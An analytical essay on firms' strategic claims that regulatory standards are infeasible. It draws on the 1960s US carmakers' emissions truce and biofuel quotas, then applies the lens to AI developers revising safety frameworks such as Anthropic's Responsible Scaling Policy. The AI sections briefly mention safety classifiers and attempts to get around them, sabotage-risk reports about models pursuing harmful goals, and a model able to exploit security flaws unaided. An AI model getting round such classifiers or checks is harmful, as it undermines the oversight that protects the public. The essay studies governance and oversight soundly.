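A firm's claim that it cannot meet a standard is strategic if the firm knows the claim is false or has held back the work needed to meet the standard. The second case is harder to detect because the claim is true when the firm makes it. Testing the firm's best prototype will not reveal that the firm held back work, so an investigator has to look at budgets, staff and instructions to engineers.

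If a firm complies quickly after a regulator refuses an extension, that is some evidence that it lied about feasibility, but not proof. A crash programme can succeed where a sensible engineer expected failure, often at a higher cost. Staff at a large company may also disagree about what is feasible, with researchers more hopeful than the people who run the factories.

### Why two firms that could comply may both wait

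An example with invented numbers shows why firms might claim that a feasible standard is impossible. Two carmakers can each comply at a cost of 40, and the fine for missing the deadline is 200. If neither complies, the government would have to stop all car sales to enforce the rule, so the chance of enforcement is only 0.1 and each firm's expected fine is 20. If one firm complies, people can still buy cars, so the chance of enforcement rises to 0.7 and the other firm's expected fine is 140.

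| Average cost to a firm | If its rival waits | If its rival complies |
|---|---|---|
| It complies | 40 | 40 |
| It waits, facing the fine of 200 | 20 | 140 |
| It waits, facing a fee of 60 | 54 | 54 |

Under the fine, each firm's best choice is to do what its rival does. Both may wait, telling the regulator that the standard is impossible, or both may comply. They prefer waiting, which costs them half as much, but it is a fragile arrangement. If r is the chance that the rival will comply, waiting costs

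20(1 − r) + 140r = 20 + 120r.

This exceeds 40 when r is greater than one in six, so a modest suspicion about the rival is enough to make a firm start preparing. Firms that want to keep waiting need some assurance that nobody will move first.

A fee of 60 that the government enforces with probability 0.9 costs a firm 54 on average, so complying for 40 is cheaper whatever the rival does. The fee is less than a third of the fine, but the government can collect it while the factories stay open. The fee also helps separate true claims of infeasibility from false ones, because a firm that can comply for 40 gains nothing by claiming it can't, while a firm whose real cost is 70 will pay the fee and keep selling, as some truck-engine makers have done with nonconformance penalties.

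### Two models of held-back research

In the example the technology already exists. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao 1988) models the earlier stage, when firms decide how much research to do. In the model, the regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance, and the industry chooses its research jointly. If the regulator does not know how much the industry could invent, the industry has reason to invest too little, because poor results may look like proof that the task is hard and lead the regulator to relax the standard.

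Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, found that firms can have reason to hold back even when the regulator knows everything about them. His model has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a standard x, the share of pollution that firms must remove from each unit they sell.
2. Each firm chooses how much to innovate, I.
3. The regulator sees the results and resets x to whatever is now best for society.
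4. The firms compete for customers.

The standard raises a firm's cost per unit by

αx + λx² − φxI,

where α, λ and φ are positive constants. A stricter standard costs more, and innovation takes some of that cost away. But cheaper compliance also makes a stricter standard worthwhile to the regulator at the third step, so a firm that innovates invites a tougher rule. Puller calls this the ratchet effect. He solved the model numerically for a monopoly and for two identical competitors, with and without a regulator who is bound by the first announcement.

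| | Final standard | Innovation per firm | Share of the possible gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, regulator bound | 0.90 | 0.12 | 98% |
| Monopoly, regulator free to revise | 0.77 | 0 | 83% |
| Two firms, regulator bound | 0.98 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms, regulator free to revise | 0.97 | 0.08 | 99% |

The monopolist stops innovating when the regulator can revise the standard. Two competitors hardly slow down, because competition creates much of the pressure that a binding deadline would. If one firm holds back, its rival may innovate, which could lead the regulator to tighten the standard and leave the first firm with the higher costs.

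That protection disappears if firms share what they learn. When 60% of each firm's technology passes to its rival, innovation in the two-firm case falls from 0.08 to 0.02, and at 80% it falls to zero.

The result changes when firms' compliance costs differ. When the laggard's costs are only somewhat higher than the leader's, the leader has almost no reason to do more, because the regulator would relax the standard to keep the market competitive. The D.C. Circuit had the same worry about Ford in 1973. When the gap is much wider, the leader may innovate heavily to bring about a standard that drives the laggard out of business. For some of these wider gaps, it innovates more than it would under a binding standard. Puller warns that such results depend on the equations and numbers he chose and does not try to generalise them.

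In the model, firms also have a motive to tell regulators that a standard is easy to meet. Puller's example is the oil company Unocal, which in June 1991 gave California's regulators research indicating that refiners could reduce emissions fairly cheaply by changing the composition of petrol. Unocal did not tell them that it had applied for a patent six months earlier. California adopted standards that overlapped with the patent, and courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners who infringed it. Unocal had concealed part of what the standards would cost everyone else, though its self-interest did not make its research wrong.

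### The carmakers' truce

From 1955 the American carmakers had an arrangement close to the worst case in Puller's model. A cross-licensing agreement, renewed in 1960 and 1965, let each company use the others' patents on pollution controls without paying royalties. If one company bought an expensive patent from an outside inventor, the others could share the cost and use it too. No company could therefore expect much advantage from solving the problem first.

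Justice Department lawyers put the arrangement before a grand jury in the 1960s and drafted a memorandum recommending criminal charges. Congressman Phillip Burton obtained a copy and published it in the Congressional Record (1971). According to the lawyers, the companies had also agreed to announce any solution together and to install devices only on an agreed date. The patent manager of their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, confirmed this understanding to the grand jury.

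This was the assurance that the two firms in the example lack. The companies also put pressure on any company that acted alone. In 1961 a Du Pont chemist asked Charles Heinen, who ran Chrysler's pollution work, why the company did not seek California's approval for its own system. Heinen replied that the rest of the industry would have "severely chastised" Chrysler. When Chrysler did apply two years later and sold cleaner cars to Los Angeles County, Ford's president complained in a handwritten note that Chrysler was "playing us as suckers".

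The companies had a respectable argument for cooperating. A Chrysler vice president said in 1955 that sharing knowledge would produce a solution faster, and the federal government had encouraged the companies to work together. Pollution controls raised the price of a car and did nothing for its driver, so a company that installed them alone might lose sales. A common installation date could have solved that problem by getting every company to install them sooner, but the documents that the lawyers quoted mostly show the companies using it to delay installation.

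### What the files contained

The files leave little doubt that the carmakers were being strategic in 1964 when they said they could not fit exhaust controls in California before model year 1967. At the time, Ford's executives told their staff to be ready for 1966. In June a confidential Ford memorandum recommended that "the 1967 goal remain our public posture". The same month Chrysler told a supplier, TRW, that it could offer its system on 1965 cars if necessary.

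Ford was giving California a later date than the one it was working to, although an order to prepare does not prove that its engineers were sure of success. General Motors has a better defence. Its system needed an air pump, and it developed one that year in a crash programme of five or six months. One of its research managers later wrote that the industry could meet the 1966 date only because California exempted many combinations of engine and transmission. A member of the state's board testified that these exemptions covered less than 4% of cars.

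The clearest case of companies holding back work is a less familiar dispute over fumes from the crankcase, the housing around an engine's crankshaft. Some fuel and exhaust leaks past the pistons into the crankcase, and in older cars it escaped into the air. Experts attributed about a quarter of a car's pollution to this leak. A simple valve could return most of the fumes to the engine, and a closed version could capture the rest. In December 1962 California decided to require the closed version on 1964 models. The automakers' trade association objected that the companies had already finalized their 1964 designs.

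The following March, H. F. Barr of General Motors told colleagues that none of the company's divisions should change its plans for the start of 1964 production, because a change would "jeopardize the industry position" with California. He added that Chrysler was withdrawing changes it had already scheduled. The companies were making sure that their designs really were fixed. California insisted, and the companies installed the closed system from 1 January 1964.

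Carmakers also took longer than necessary to adopt the simpler valve. It was already on California's 1961 cars, and the trade association put its cost to the customer at about $10. Ford's engineers saw no reason it could not go on every car the company built for 1962. In June 1961 the association asked its members why they should not install it nationwide, and a General Motors engineer remarked that the association was "specifically looking for problems that will justify a negative decision". The valve became standard in 1963, after a senator threatened legislation.

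Other documents show that in 1959 the scientific director of General Motors complained that the company's work on exhaust was at a "minimal level". Its researchers published a paper in 1958 on petrol that evaporates from the carburettor, and one of its engineers patented a remedy in 1961. But the company did not decide that it needed a development programme until September 1964, when California was about to regulate this evaporation.

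Prosecutors choose documents that help their case, and no defence lawyer cross-examined these witnesses. Still, the memorandum rejects some accusations, which makes the rest of its account more believable. It finds insufficient evidence that the companies had boycotted outside inventors' devices, since the carmakers' own systems compared well on cost and performance. It also finds nothing to support a story that General Motors had bought 25% more valves from TRW in return for slower work on a pollution device. The actual increase in 1960 was about 19%, the same as the rise in the whole industry's car sales.

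### A settlement without a verdict

The grand jury sat for eighteen months and issued no indictment. In January 1969 the Justice Department filed a civil suit instead. It accused the companies and their association of "hindering and delaying" pollution controls since 1953, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. After eight months of negotiation, the department and the defendants agreed to a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial.

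Many states and cities wanted the companies to admit liability, because an admission would have helped them sue for damages. The companies refused to settle on those terms. Judge Curtis, of the federal district court in Los Angeles, approved the decree that October in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). He thought the decree gave the government nearly everything it could have won at trial, and he called the government's legal theory "novel and unadjudicated". Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the companies had conspired to delay anything.

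States, cities and private citizens also sued, asking the court to make carmakers pay to install pollution controls on older cars. Judge Real dismissed 34 of these suits in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973). He was willing to assume that the companies had agreed to delay devices they could readily produce, but he held that antitrust law protects competition and that the plaintiffs' real complaint was about dirty air. By then the plaintiffs had conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. How long the agreement delayed the devices remains unknown.

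The decree ended the companies' exchange of research and barred them from presenting a united front to regulators. By 1973 even the plaintiffs said the companies were "competing like crazy". General Motors soon broke with Ford and Chrysler over converters, as the model predicts when firms stop sharing technology. The decree was only one possible cause, since the 1970 act had given the companies more to lose and Honda had introduced a cleaner engine.

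In 1981 the Justice Department agreed with the carmakers not to renew the decree. Curtis set the agreement aside in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.* (1981) because the department had not published an explanation or invited public comment.

### Forecast and actual costs

Most disputes never reach a grand jury. In those cases, researchers can at least compare a rule's expected cost with its actual cost. A large gap shows how far such forecasts tend to err in one direction, though it does not show that anyone was lying.

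*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared forecast and actual total costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecasts, mostly made by the regulators themselves, were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. Agencies have little reason to exaggerate the cost of their own rules, so a forecast can be too high without being strategic, though agencies often depend on industry for their data.

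The total cost can also mislead, because many rules cost less than expected when they removed less pollution than expected. Suppose an agency predicts that firms will remove 100 tons at $10 a ton, for a total of $1,000. If they remove only 70 tons at $11 a ton, the total is $770. The agency has overestimated the total cost by about 30%, even though each ton cost more than it predicted, and has also overestimated the benefits. For rules issued by the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency, Harrington and colleagues found that estimates of the cost per unit were too high about as often as they were too low.

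Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in the journal version of the study, cite unforeseen innovation as an important reason that unit costs sometimes turned out lower than predicted. This was especially true of rules that used economic incentives, such as charges or tradable permits, and left firms free to find the cheapest method. Overestimates of this kind look more like honest error than deceit, unless the firms already knew of the cheaper method.

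Later research has not produced a simple rate of error. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined the published evidence on 13 major EPA regulations. Most of the studies they reviewed address how firms complied, and only some address the cost per unit. Agencies also misjudge benefits. *Presume Much*, an article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, describes reviews by the research group Resources for the Future. In those reviews, regulators had overestimated benefits by at least 25% in 10 of 22 cases, were roughly right in six and had underestimated them in the other six.

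The evidence on cars supports the same conclusion as the carmakers' files, though less strongly. According to a report for the California Air Resources Board, the industry typically opposes emission rules as too costly or technically infeasible, but then the effect on vehicle costs usually proves modest or the government phases the rule in gradually. Earlier analyses of car prices over several decades could not detect any effect from emission or safety rules. The report therefore concentrated on 1975 and on 1979 to 1981, when the standards tightened sharply, and even then found only a minor effect on total sales of new cars. But a gradual rule costs less than the abrupt one that a company warned about, so a modest final cost does not always prove the warning wrong.

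### When the claim was correct

In January 1972 the National Academy of Sciences, which had no commercial interest in the outcome, agreed with the carmakers' claim of infeasibility. This is good evidence that the carmakers were not simply lying about their test results. It is weaker evidence about how hard they had tried, because the Academy had to judge the systems that companies had built and tested. The claim was largely correct about early 1972, but the Academy's more optimistic report a year later suggests that it was too pessimistic as a forecast.

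Biofuels provide a clearer case because the firms trying to develop the technology wanted the rule to succeed. In 2007 Congress ordered refiners and fuel importers to use rising amounts of cellulosic biofuel, which producers make from straw, wood and other inedible plant material. The quota started at 100 million gallons in 2010 and was due to reach 16 billion in 2022. Almost nobody was making the fuel commercially, so Congress told the EPA to lower the quota to expected production in any year when production was expected to fall short.

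The EPA lowered the quota for cellulosic biofuel every year. It cut the 2010 quota to 6.5 million gallons, and producers registered no qualifying fuel in 2010 or 2011. For 2012, the law called for 500 million gallons, the EPA expected about 10 million, and producers registered roughly 20,000. The EPA set the 2022 quota at 630 million gallons, about 4% of the volume in the law, and most of what counted towards it was gas from landfills and similar sources.

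Producers probably did not cause this shortfall by holding back research. They were mostly separate companies from the refiners, had subsidies and a guaranteed market, and would have made money by succeeding. The annual waivers may have discouraged some investors, but they cannot explain why there was no fuel at the start.

The optimists made the larger mistake here. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit struck down the 2012 requirement because the EPA had deliberately tilted its forecast upwards to encourage production. The judges wanted a neutral prediction and objected that refiners were paying for other companies' failure. When the EPA waived part of the quota, refiners could buy credits in place of the missing fuel. The statute set the credit price at the higher of 25 cents a gallon and $3.00 minus the wholesale price of petrol, adjusted for inflation. But charging refiners for the shortfall could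 not speed up work that other firms had to do.

### Why lists of failed predictions mislead

Advocates of regulation often collect industry predictions of disaster that never came true. Such a list can be accurate and still mislead readers about how often industry is wrong, because a prediction visibly fails only when the government goes ahead with the rule.

Suppose firms make 100 infeasibility claims, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. Regulators, who have some ability to tell them apart, drop or soften the rule in response to 50 of the correct claims and 10 of the wrong ones. The other 40 rules take effect unchanged. Firms were wrong about 30 of those, or 75%, although only 40% of all their claims were wrong. A writer who collects only the striking errors will produce a list in which industry is always wrong.

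The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because the government never tests a false claim that wins an extension, and the claim may pass for a correct one. If California had accepted the carmakers' objection to the closed crankcase system, their 1964 models would have gone on sale without it, and the designs would have looked as fixed as the companies said. Cases where a company held back work on a technology are the most likely to escape notice, since the missing technology seems to confirm the claim.

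Internal documents also have a selection problem. The carmakers' files became public because prosecutors already suspected a conspiracy and a congressman leaked what they found. Nobody has searched the files of a random sample of firms that asked for more time.

### How much weight a claim deserves

The better-documented claims can be sorted by their most likely explanation.

| Claim | Most likely explanation |
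|---|---|
| 1963: closed crankcase systems cannot go on 1964 cars | Held-back work |
| 1964: California's exhaust controls must wait until 1967 | Known falsehood at Ford and Chrysler, perhaps caution at General Motors |
| 1972: the 1975 limits are out of reach | Largely correct at the time, with some held-back work |
| 1973: converters on every car risk production chaos | Probably honest error |
| 1973: the nitrogen oxides limit cannot be met in 1976 | Correct |
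| 1977: enforcing the 1978 limits would stop production | True because carmakers had not prepared |
| 2010 onwards: there is not enough cellulosic biofuel | Correct |

Claims of infeasibility were at least partly strategic in four of the seven disputes. That makes suspicion reasonable, but seven famous disputes cannot show how often such claims are strategic in general, and some of these judgements are open to argument. Enough claims of infeasibility are correct that a regulator who dismissed all such claims would make serious mistakes.

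How much a claim should change a regulator's mind depends on whether the firm would have made it anyway. Suppose the regulator starts out thinking that a standard is equally likely to be feasible or infeasible. A carmaker will certainly object if the standard is infeasible, and will object 80% of the time even if it is feasible. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, its objection raises the chance of infeasibility from 50% to

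0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 56%.

If the same warning came from a supplier that would profit from the rule and would give a false warning only 10% of the time, the chance would rise to 91%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Ruckelshaus was right in 1973 to give more weight to two converter suppliers than to the carmakers. A carmaker that says a standard is feasible, as General Motors did about converters, also deserves more attention than one that says it is infeasible, although Unocal is a reminder to ask what the firm hopes to sell.

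Regulators should therefore give very little weight to an infeasibility claim on its own. They should give it much more weight when the firm's internal schedule and research budget are consistent with it, and when independent experts and potential suppliers agree. In the disputes of the 1960s, the most useful records were instructions to engineers about what to prepare and when.

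## 2023 to 2026: the capability thresholds AI developers set and revised

Congress set the dates for carmakers, but AI developers have mostly set their own conditions. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy implied that Anthropic would stop training and releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise, partly because it thought one company could not meet the later requirements alone. Anthropic made this claim of infeasibility and, because it set its own policy, also decided to accept it.

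### From a test to a safeguard

A safety framework is an if-then rule. The developer names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it and decides whether the results cross a threshold. If they do, the framework requires the developer to put certain safeguards in place, usually before releasing the model and sometimes before continuing training.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, sets a threshold for chemical and biological weapons of known types. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic must then apply protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers), rewards for people who report ways around the classifiers,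 and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Anthropic first applied these protections in May 2025.

The difficult step is deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Explaining its February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a model that passes a test of biological knowledge may still be of little use to someone in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish. The EPA and the carmakers argued about forecasts, but they could measure a finished car's exhaust on a test stand.

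The threshold for automated research is even harder to measure. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major reason. The doubled pace must exceed both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate further.

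Doubling here means two years' progress in one. If progress multiplies a model's effective scale by g in a normal year, then progress at a times the normal speed multiplies it by

gᵃ.

In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so g is 3 × 3 = 9, and doubling the pace gives 9² = 81.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the example, a factor of 1.97 would multiply the effective scale by about 76 in a year, compared with 81 for a factor of two. No one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most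 of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

### Who decides

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a detailed framework. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so the table describes the April 2025 version.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company | The company |
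| Who judges whether a model has crossed one | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal safety teams and review councils |
| Who may change the framework | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company | The company |
| What follows a breach | Internal investigation and correction, with notice to the board in serious cases | No fixed penalty | No fixed penalty |

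Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to represent the public interest in its governance. The Trust and the board must both approve a risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers are already creating.

For car exhaust, Congress set the limits, the EPA judged requests for delay, the National Academy of Sciences gave an independent opinion, and a court reviewed the result. Under the AI frameworks, each developer does nearly all of this itself. Gerard and Lave blamed the long delay of airbags partly on an agency that could change its own deadlines. An AI developer has even more reason than that agency to change its own rule, because it also pays for compliance.

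Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report violations anonymously, and commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year. These internal checks make it harder to break the policy secretly, but they do little to stop the company from changing it openly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that the Financial Times described OpenAI's team for assessing catastrophic risks as disbanded in July 2026, while OpenAI says that the team remains.

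### The Seoul deadline

The clearest promise with a deadline came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds it had set.

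Twelve of the 20 signatories had published something by about the time of the Paris summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Meta, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the last days before the deadline. Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China were among those that had published nothing comparable.

xAI met the date only with a draft, which covered unspecified future models and not the ones it was building. It promised a revised version within three months and took about six.

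The late rush suggests that a date can speed up work even when nobody enforces it. But the Seoul deadline tested only whether companies would publish a framework, which takes little effort and is easy for anyone to verify. A promise to hold back a finished model is harder to keep, because the company could lose its place in the market, and harder to check, because outsiders seldom know enough to tell whether the model should have been held back.

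Studies that score the companies have a similar difficulty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government in 2023. The average score was a little over half overall and 17% for protecting model weights. The scores were based only on what companies had disclosed, so a low score for security may reflect secrecy as well as neglect.

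*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a stated capability level at which the company would pause development, which means a company could keep every promise in such a framework without ever having to pause.

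### Changes made close to the trigger

Carmakers sought extensions as their deadlines approached. AI developers have no fixed deadlines for most safeguards, but several revisions came shortly before or after a model reached a capability threshold, or when one seemed about to.

| Developer and date | Change | What happened around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 31 March 2025 | Gave up a promise to define tests for the next safety level before developing models at the current one | ASL-3 protections took effect in May, with the next level still largely undefined |
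| Anthropic, 14 May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop | ASL-3 protections took effect eight days later |
| Anthropic, 24 February 2026 | Removed the threshold for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said this threshold was getting harder to rule out |
| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for automated research | Anthropic declared the threshold met in November |
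| OpenAI, August 2026 | Was rewriting its framework | OpenAI declared on 1 September that a model had reached its highest cybersecurity threshold |

This pattern is suspicious, but timing alone does not prove bad faith. A developer learns the most about a threshold when its models come close to it, so it is also most likely to find mistakes in the definition then.

The May 2025 change shows how to tell the difference. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the classifiers than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is sensible, but it does not seem to depend on anything Anthropic had just discovered. A company that revises a standard eight days before it applies should be able to point to new evidence. Otherwise, outsiders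 may reasonably suspect that it could not meet the old standard.

The February change is easier to defend, because Anthropic was already doing much of the required work before it removed the requirement. Under the old policy, once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic had to describe the risk that the model might pursue harmful goals and explain how it had reduced that risk. Anthropic had already promised to write a report on sabotage for each new model clearly more capable than its Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached that threshold, and it published one on 10 February.

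In July Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. This made the threshold harder to reach, but Anthropic declared four months later that it had been met.

OpenAI's revision followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence about Astra, a then-unreleased model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, stated that Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could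 find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Revising its rules therefore did not stop OpenAI from declaring that Astra had met a threshold requiring expensive safeguards.

Anthropic has also missed a routine deadline and then relaxed it. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy, and the next version of the policy allowed six months. Anthropic said the quarterly schedule had made its teams favor frequent tests over good ones. The delay did no harm, but the episode resembles a carmaker's extension on a small scale, except that nobody outside the company had to approve it.

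### When a rival goes first

A developer may also lower its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to allow weaker safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls this an "escape clause" and notes that it appeared in a footnote.

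In April 2025, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections.

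The reasoning behind such clauses is that one careful company achieves little if attackers can use a careless company's model. That is true as far as it goes, but every company can use the same argument. Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%.

If one developer withdrew, the chance would fall to about 17%. Each of the ten could truthfully say that it adds less than two percentage points and that the others create nearly all the danger. These numbers are invented, but they show how ten small, defensible additions can produce a total risk that nobody would accept.

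Congress's exception for car exhaust was much narrower than these clauses, because an outside agency had to approve each suspension and each suspension lasted only a year. Anthropic's 2024 clause had no time limit and required no outside approval. Anthropic did say that if it used the clause, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Regulation is the only remedy that would also bind careless companies.

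### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

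The most important safeguard that Anthropic changed from a requirement to a recommendation was stronger security for more dangerous models. The old policy called for roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research organisation that grades security by the attackers it can withstand. That level would protect a model's weights against theft by hostile states. Anthropic still promised to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections.

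Anthropic replaced the old promise with two kinds of public document. In a risk report, due every three to six months, the company assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals. Anthropic says these "are not hard commitments," but it will publicly grade its progress on them.

The early record of the Roadmap is good. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* include a goal to build an internal system that could find ways around Anthropic's classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 and reported finishing on 6 October 2026. It had also launched its planned projects on unconventional security by early April. But Anthropic chose goals it considered achievable and then judged its own success, so meeting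 them is weak evidence of how it would treat a goal that proved much harder than expected.

The current policy still contains promises to delay, but they are conditional and apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
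| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained | To delay until it matches those competitors' safeguards |
| A competitor is close, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

The last situation is the most likely, because developers keep their progress and security secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and in April 2026 it added wording to clarify that it is free to do so. But a company was always free to pause, and that freedom gives competitors and governments no assurance that it will.

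Williams and Freund see the main change as a change of default. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals' safeguards were poor. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals' are good or if it has a clear lead. The default matters when evidence is scarce. A strict one probably helped the EPA's Tier II car limits survive, whereas under Anthropic's new policy, uncertainty about competitors favours going ahead.

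Anthropic has revised version 3 four times, mostly in small ways. In April it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The July changes produced the policy's ninth version in less than three years. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

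### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argues mainly that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The D.C. Circuit worried in 1973 that a carmaker could lose by preparing early. An AI developer that pauses alone would be worse off than that carmaker, because no government has imposed the standard on its rivals.

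Another reason was that the thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty about whether one had been crossed weakened the public case for action. It also found that governments were moving slowly and had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

Anthropic's last reason is that some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. Of its reasons, this is the closest to a carmaker's claim that a standard is technically impossible. As evidence, Anthropic cites RAND's view that Security Level 5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

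RAND's assessment is useful evidence because RAND has no stake in Anthropic's schedule. But for automated research, the security level that Anthropic moved to its list of recommendations was roughly Level 4. A company that cannot reach Level 5 may still be able to reach Level 4 if it spends enough time and money and accepts enough inconvenience to its researchers. Anthropic also found that ASL-3, once a future requirement too, was feasible at a reasonable cost. It has not published comparable evidence that Level 4 is out of reach.

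Williams and Freund describe a further problem with the old policy, which is that it gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Let K be the cost of declaring a threshold met, D the damage to the company if people learn that it kept quiet, and m the chance that they do. A company that cares only about its own interests will declare the threshold met when

m × D > K.

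If a declaration requires a long pause, K is very large, and the company has a strong incentive to find the evidence inconclusive. Lowering K makes honesty easier, but only by requiring less of the company. Outside inspection, which raises m, would encourage honesty without weakening the safeguard.

### Broken promise or honest correction?

Critics reply that a promise is worth having only if the company keeps it when doing so becomes a burden. Anthropic changed its policy when the next thresholds were coming into view and the burden of meeting them was becoming clear. The original promise was supposed to make Anthropic's staff prepare stronger safeguards early and to show other companies that someone would really stop. By Kydland and Prescott's argument about time inconsistency, once people expect a company to revise a promise before it takes effect, its next promise has much less influence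 on its staff and on other companies.

According to Williams and Freund, some people complained that Anthropic had let its promise appear more binding than it was. The escape clause had made the promise conditional from the start, but many readers took it as firm, and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund also worry that other developers, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will now weaken their own promises without adding risk reports or roadmaps.

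They began with a rather negative view of the change but came to see it more favourably as they studied it. They compare three choices Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which in its view would have put it behind less careful developers. It could have kept the wording and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate the risk from its own models. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, because a promise that nobody will keep misleads the people who rely on it.

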